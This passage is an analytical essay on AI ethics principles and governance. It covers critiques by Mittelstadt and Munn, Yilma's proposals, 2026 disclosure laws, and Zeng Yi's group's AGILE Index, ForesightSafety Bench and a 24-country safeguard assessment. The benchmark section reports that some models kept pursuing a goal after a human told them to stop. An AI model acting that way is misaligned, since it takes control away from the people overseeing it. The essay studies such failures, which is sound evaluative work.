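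Munn overstates some of the evidence. Munn cites the ACM experiment as showing that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", but the experiment did not observe anyone at work.

A published reply to Munn, which Yilma cites in the article discussed below, accepts that many guidelines are vague but says they are in their "methodological adolescence". More detailed guidelines already exist, including one with over 70 requirements. A guideline can also leave the meaning of fairness open and still require a developer to choose a measure, test the system against it and tell users which one it chose. The reply points out that law or certification can enforce guidelines, which were never meant to enforce themselves.

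This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless. In the lending example, both banks would have to disclose their rule, and customers and regulators could then object to it. Disclosure is less reassuring for a rejected applicant who has no other bank to go to. The reply on enforcement is largely a concession to Mittelstadt, who argued only that principles are not enough on their own.

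Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, defends principles as a starting point for law and institutions. The European Union's AI Act followed ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, and in countries without AI legislation, principles partly fill the gap. But Yilma fears that principles could fade, as most Internet bills of rights did when attention moved elsewhere. Campaigners and some governments produced many of these declarations of digital rights after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. Brazil's internet law of 2014 was one of the few to have a lasting legal effect.

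Yilma proposes four changes to how AI principles are written. Writers should build on earlier work over a sustained period. They should gain legitimacy by including more countries and cultures and by tying principles to established law. An international institution, such as UNESCO or the OECD, should organise the process and clarify disputed terms. The principles should also specify who has to do what, as some Internet bills of rights did by giving duties directly to technology companies.

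The proposal addresses real weaknesses, but Yilma leaves open how the institution would work. Two of the aims may also conflict, because including more parties makes a text more legitimate but can make it vaguer, as with UNESCO's compromise over "harmony".

### The four gaps in 2026

Mittelstadt wrote that if AI ethics produced a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties to users, "a principled approach could be deemed successful". Some binding law now exists, and the four gaps have changed unevenly.

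The lack of a common aim has changed least. Developers still answer mainly to their employers and investors. The new laws require companies to manage and report risks, which is different from a doctor's duty to put the patient first.

Professional norms have developed somewhat. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies moving from principles towards specific requirements for developing, testing and releasing models. But the gap between the median framework, at 18%, and the combined best practice, at 54%, suggests that the industry has not yet agreed on a standard of care.

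Methods for turning principles into practice have improved in a way that Mittelstadt did not anticipate. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which explains how its Claude models should behave and why, and which the company uses to train them. This is much closer to "injecting" values into a system than anything he reviewed in 2019. It is not yet a proven method, and Anthropic asks the models to put human oversight first because training may have left them with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. It also doesn't solve the problem of justification, because a company that trains a model to be fair still has to decide what fairness requires, and users who also value fairness may disagree with its decision.

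Accountability has changed most in what developers must disclose. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give regulators their safety frameworks and every update. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. However, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover many of the uses that worried Mittelstadt, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither regime includes his proposal to license developers.

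California's fines also depend on standards that the companies write themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same criticism of voluntary commitments, which let AI companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. The law adds a penalty but still leaves the definition of safety largely to the company. The penalty may even give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break. Louis Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every substantive change to a commitment and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Companies could still lower their standards, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed.

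## The governance tools Zeng Yi's group built afterwards

After LAIP, Zeng's group built tools that assess AI projects, countries and AI models. The tools look like an answer to critics such as Mittelstadt, but that is an inference. The group is not known to have named him or similar critics in an English-language reply, though it may have done so in Chinese.

The group had also called for implementation shortly before Mittelstadt's article appeared. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released on 25 May 2019, include one titled "Subdivision and Implementation", which calls for more specific guidelines for particular uses of AI and for work to put the principles into practice, from research to application. Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance endorsed the document on the day of its release, but it doesn't assign anyone to check whether they follow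 it.

*From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, compared the Beijing principles with four other sets. It called the consensus among them fragile because of gaps and differences in wording. For example, it matched Beijing's "Be Ethical" with the principle that AI should be explainable, but "Be Ethical" also asks for fairness, less discrimination and accountability.

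### Reports and ratings for AI projects

AI Governance Online is the group's most direct attempt to help developers. According to the group's *Projects* page, the tool assesses research, products and services for technical, ethical and social risks, then produces an automated report with relevant cases and suggestions.

This is the kind of practical method Mittelstadt thought AI lacked. But the group's description includes no scoring rules and no example of a product that changed because of a report. The method's designers also have to choose a definition of fairness, so in the earlier lending example one bank's system could pass in a report while the other's failed.

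A World Privacy Forum review of 18 AI governance tools found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used unsuitable measures, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This is a good reason to want AI Governance Online's method published, though it isn't evidence against that tool in particular.

The AI for SDGs Think Tank collects AI projects and proposals that affect the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which cover subjects such as health, education and climate. It rates each project and includes negative as well as positive effects. It is closer to practice than LAIP was because it assesses projects instead of documents, but its ratings don't oblige developers to do anything.

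### How the AGILE Index scores countries

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) scores countries on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". The Beijing principles already included a similar idea. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), covered 14 countries with 39 indicators. The second, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered 40 countries with 43 indicators.

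Both editions have four pillars, which count equally towards the total. The averages below are from 2025.

| Pillar | Examples of what it includes | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | AI papers, patents, supercomputers, investment | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | AI incidents, general quality of government | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | Strategies, principles, laws, standards | 58 | 38 |
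| Governance effectiveness | Public attitudes, inclusion, open models, research | 43 | 46 |

A quarter of a country's governance score therefore comes from how much AI it develops, so a country could raise its total by building supercomputers even if it did nothing to govern them.

The instruments pillar mostly records whether something exists. One of its seven equally weighted parts records only whether a government has issued national AI principles or norms. This is cruder than LAIP's topic coverage, which at least depended on what the principles were about. Other checks are more demanding. A national AI strategy gets credit for an implementation plan only if it contains measurable targets or specific, workable actions, though a government can still publish a good plan and not carry it out.

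The scoring of laws has a similar weakness. Countries that implement the EU's AI Act get 100 points for having a comprehensive AI law, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but had not yet taken effect.

### From authors' names to a score

The gender ratio of AI researchers, one of the indicators of effectiveness, shows how the index turns raw data into a score:

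1. The researchers collect a year of AI papers from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A paper counts if it appeared in a listed AI journal or conference, or if its title contains a term such as "machine learning".
2. They assign each author to a country using the address of the author's institution. If there is no address, they infer the country from the author's collaborators.
3. Software guesses each author's gender from their name. Where it can't, the researchers count 22.9% of the unidentified authors as women.
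4. They convert each country's result into a score that depends on how far it is from the average.

The basic conversion, limited to the range from 0 to 100, is:

score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, μ is the average for all countries, and σ measures how spread out the figures are. The appendix calls σ the variance, but it is almost certainly the standard deviation. For this indicator, the researchers repeat the conversion on different parts of the data so that a few extreme figures don't leave the rest bunched together.

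Suppose a country has 1,000 authors, and the software identifies 240 women and 560 men. Of the remaining 200, the researchers count about 46 as women, which makes 286 women, or 28.6%. If countries average 26% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the basic formula gives 25 × (28.6 − 26) / 5 + 50 = 63.

The score is then averaged with four other inclusion indicators, such as internet use by older people. Inclusion is one of five parts of the effectiveness pillar, which is a quarter of the total. The gender ratio therefore has a weight of 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1%, before a later rescaling.

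The underlying estimate is shaky. The 2024 edition reported that only about one in five AI researchers was a woman. The 2025 edition reports 2.2 men for each woman, or about 31% women, and dates the one-in-five figure to 2017. Much of this difference probably comes from changes in method and sample.

### What "effectiveness" measures

According to the 2024 edition, the effectiveness pillar reflects how well AI governance works in practice. None of its indicators measures whether developers comply with rules or whether rules reduce harm.

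The index measures public trust with an Ipsos survey on whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. A country where people wrongly trust these companies would score higher than one where people are rightly suspicious. Countries also score higher on this pillar when their businesses are willing to adopt AI, which may have little to do with how well AI is governed. The pillar's measures of public understanding include school mathematics scores and Google searches about AI.

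A country could have equal numbers of male and female researchers while its police used a discriminatory facial recognition system. Open models let outsiders inspect a system but can also make misuse harder to prevent. Gender balance and open models may still be worth encouraging for other reasons.

Counting research papers has the same problems as counting words in principles. The index classifies a paper as governance research if its title contains a keyword such as "privacy", "transparency" or "for human". Taken literally, this rule would include a technical paper called "A neural network for human pose estimation". The results also seem to depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Governance research made up 3–4% of AI papers in the 2024 edition, but the 2025 edition, with revised keywords, gave 10.4% for 2020 and 14.4% for 2025.

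The 2024 edition also counted reported applications of AI to the SDGs. The 2025 edition dropped this indicator but kept the count of papers on the subject, which moved the index further from practice.

The results also give reason to doubt that the effectiveness pillar measures effectiveness. Zeng and colleagues expected countries that implemented their governance instruments well to score higher on it. But in 2025 high-income countries scored 20 points higher than middle-income countries on instruments and 3 points lower on effectiveness. The simplest explanation is that people in richer countries are more sceptical of AI, though there could be others, such as better implementation in middle-income countries.

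The indicator that most directly measures harm is the number of recorded AI incidents. The index puts it under governance environment, as a pressure that countries face, rather than under effectiveness. It would be an imperfect outcome measure, because a country with a freer press or better reporting may record more incidents without suffering more harm.

### China's move to first place

The United States led the 2024 index with 72.3 points, and China was second with 68.5. The two countries swapped places in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, and cite the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety as an example. They describe China's policies as more consistent and stable.

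The published scoring rules don't fully support this explanation. A country that lost a comprehensive law while drafting another would drop from 100 to 50 on one indicator. That indicator is one of three on legislation, legislation is one of seven parts of its pillar, and there are four pillars. If no further rescaling applies, the total would fall by 50 / (3 × 7 × 4), or about 0.6 points. The American lead the year before was 3.8 points. The repeal may have lowered other indicators too. But the appendix uses the United States as an example of a country that gets the full 100 points, because it has a comprehensive law in force and others in development.

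The order could also have changed because the 2025 edition added indicators and 26 countries, and many scores depend on the average of all the countries in the sample. It is therefore hard to say how much of the swap reflects a change in American or Chinese governance.

A Chinese national science programme funded both editions of the index, and Beijing's science and technology commission helped to fund the second. This makes independent checks more important because the index ranks China, though it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the results in China's favour.

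Missing data is another reason for caution. If the previous edition has a figure, the researchers multiply it by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise they estimate it from the country's other scores. The Ipsos survey covers 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 have no direct figure for trust in AI. Estimating trust from other scores assumes that a country that does well on other indicators also does well on trust, which can make its performance look more even than it is.

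### Who uses AGILE, and whether other indices agree

There seems to be no documented case of a government changing its policy because of AGILE, and little detailed outside criticism of it. The publicity has been favourable. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024) presented China's second place as a national success, although it also reported the country's weakness in data centres.

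The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* praises the AGILE index for revealing gaps between policy and enforcement, but the index has little data on enforcement. The article also credits the high scores of Singapore, Britain and South Korea partly to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision, but the 2025 edition of the index had dropped its indicator for sandboxes. The article is evidence that AGILE attracted attention abroad, but not that its measurements are sound.

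Another Chinese index, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, puts the United States first, with 77.5 points to China's 71.4. Its researchers are mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai. It covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The two indices also place India differently. Fudan's puts it in the second tier with France, Britain and Germany, while AGILE classes it as a "Foundation Seeker", with relatively low scores on all four pillars. The indices cover different years, but much of the difference probably comes from what each one measures, as it did with comparisons of AI principles.

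The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) deducts points from countries for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, but its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index doesn't directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims or how AI affects human rights. AGILE would be clearer if it stated the same limits and renamed its effectiveness pillar.

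### Testing how models behave

The group's strongest response to the principles-to-practice gap is a test of AI models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 language models across 94 kinds of risk, from leaking private information to resisting shutdown. Zeng is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The test gives models questions and tasks, records how often they respond unsafely, and produces a safety profile for each.

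Nearly all the models did well on basic content safety, such as refusing to help with crime. They did considerably worse when acting as agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and on risks in scientific research, social manipulation and loss of human control. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing a goal after a human told them to stop.

Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had more time to train models on the older, better-defined risks. They also argue that many models have learned to avoid sensitive words without understanding the harm a request could cause. This resembles the objection to keyword counts, since a model can avoid sensitive words and still behave badly.

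The Beijing institute ranked Claude models, made by the American company Anthropic, as the safest overall. DeepSeek optimised V3.2-Speciale for long reasoning, and it did worse on several measures than the standard V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview was safer on basic risks than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

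The benchmark addresses the objection about vague words fairly well for some risks. "Human control" could mean many things in a list of principles, but a test can check whether a model stops when someone tells it to. The benchmark works less well for contested subjects such as misinformation and hateful speech.

It also tests models, not the companies that make them. A good result doesn't show that a company monitors its products or compensates the people they harm, and a bad result has no consequences unless a developer, customer or regulator acts on it. Developers have released newer models since February 2026, so the rankings are out of date.

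### Safeguards in 24 countries

Zeng compared countries again in November 2026, when he led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The assessment uses 22 indicators to compare how prepared 24 countries are for risks from the most capable AI systems, and its method avoids several of AGILE's problems.

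The assessors used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and recorded the evidence for each answer. They then placed the country in one of five tiers on each indicator, based on the answers. They did not calculate total scores or rank the countries, so a country can't make up for missing safeguards with a large number of patents.

The method also distinguishes having a rule from using it. For example, to reach the top two tiers for controlling the deployment of AI, a country must have arrangements for suspending or withdrawing systems, and its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted at least one since the start of 2024. The World Internet Conference describes countries in these tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

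| Safeguard | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Disclosing safety information | 10 |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling risks in deployment | 5 |
| Governing data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 |

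Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for any of the last four. The weakness in incident reporting matters especially because, without reports, it is hard to tell whether any other safeguard works.

The criteria partly explain the contrast between the top and bottom of the table. A country can reach the second tier for standards by publishing some, taking part in an international standards committee and having a plan for further work. It doesn't have to show that any company follows the standards. The criteria for deployment controls are harder to meet because they require a record of action.

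Requiring action makes a regulator that has had no reason to suspend a system look less prepared than one that has suspended one. The assessors also answer "no" when they find no public evidence, which may penalise countries that publish little. This is still more transparent than filling gaps with estimates, and the assessors say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a safeguard is missing.

This is the group's best answer so far to the criticism that comparisons only count documents. But it still measures preparation and official action, so a suspension counts whether or not it protected anyone.

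The World Internet Conference calls for moving "from statements of principle toward shared practices". It proposes checking companies' safety commitments by reviewing their records, testing how their systems behave, and developing technical methods such as audits that protect confidential data. It also suggests common forms for reporting incidents, and repeat tests after companies fix problems.

These proposals come close to the independent audits and binding accountability that Mittelstadt recommended in 2019, but they are voluntary. Even Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, whose staff contributed to the work, do not have to adopt them.
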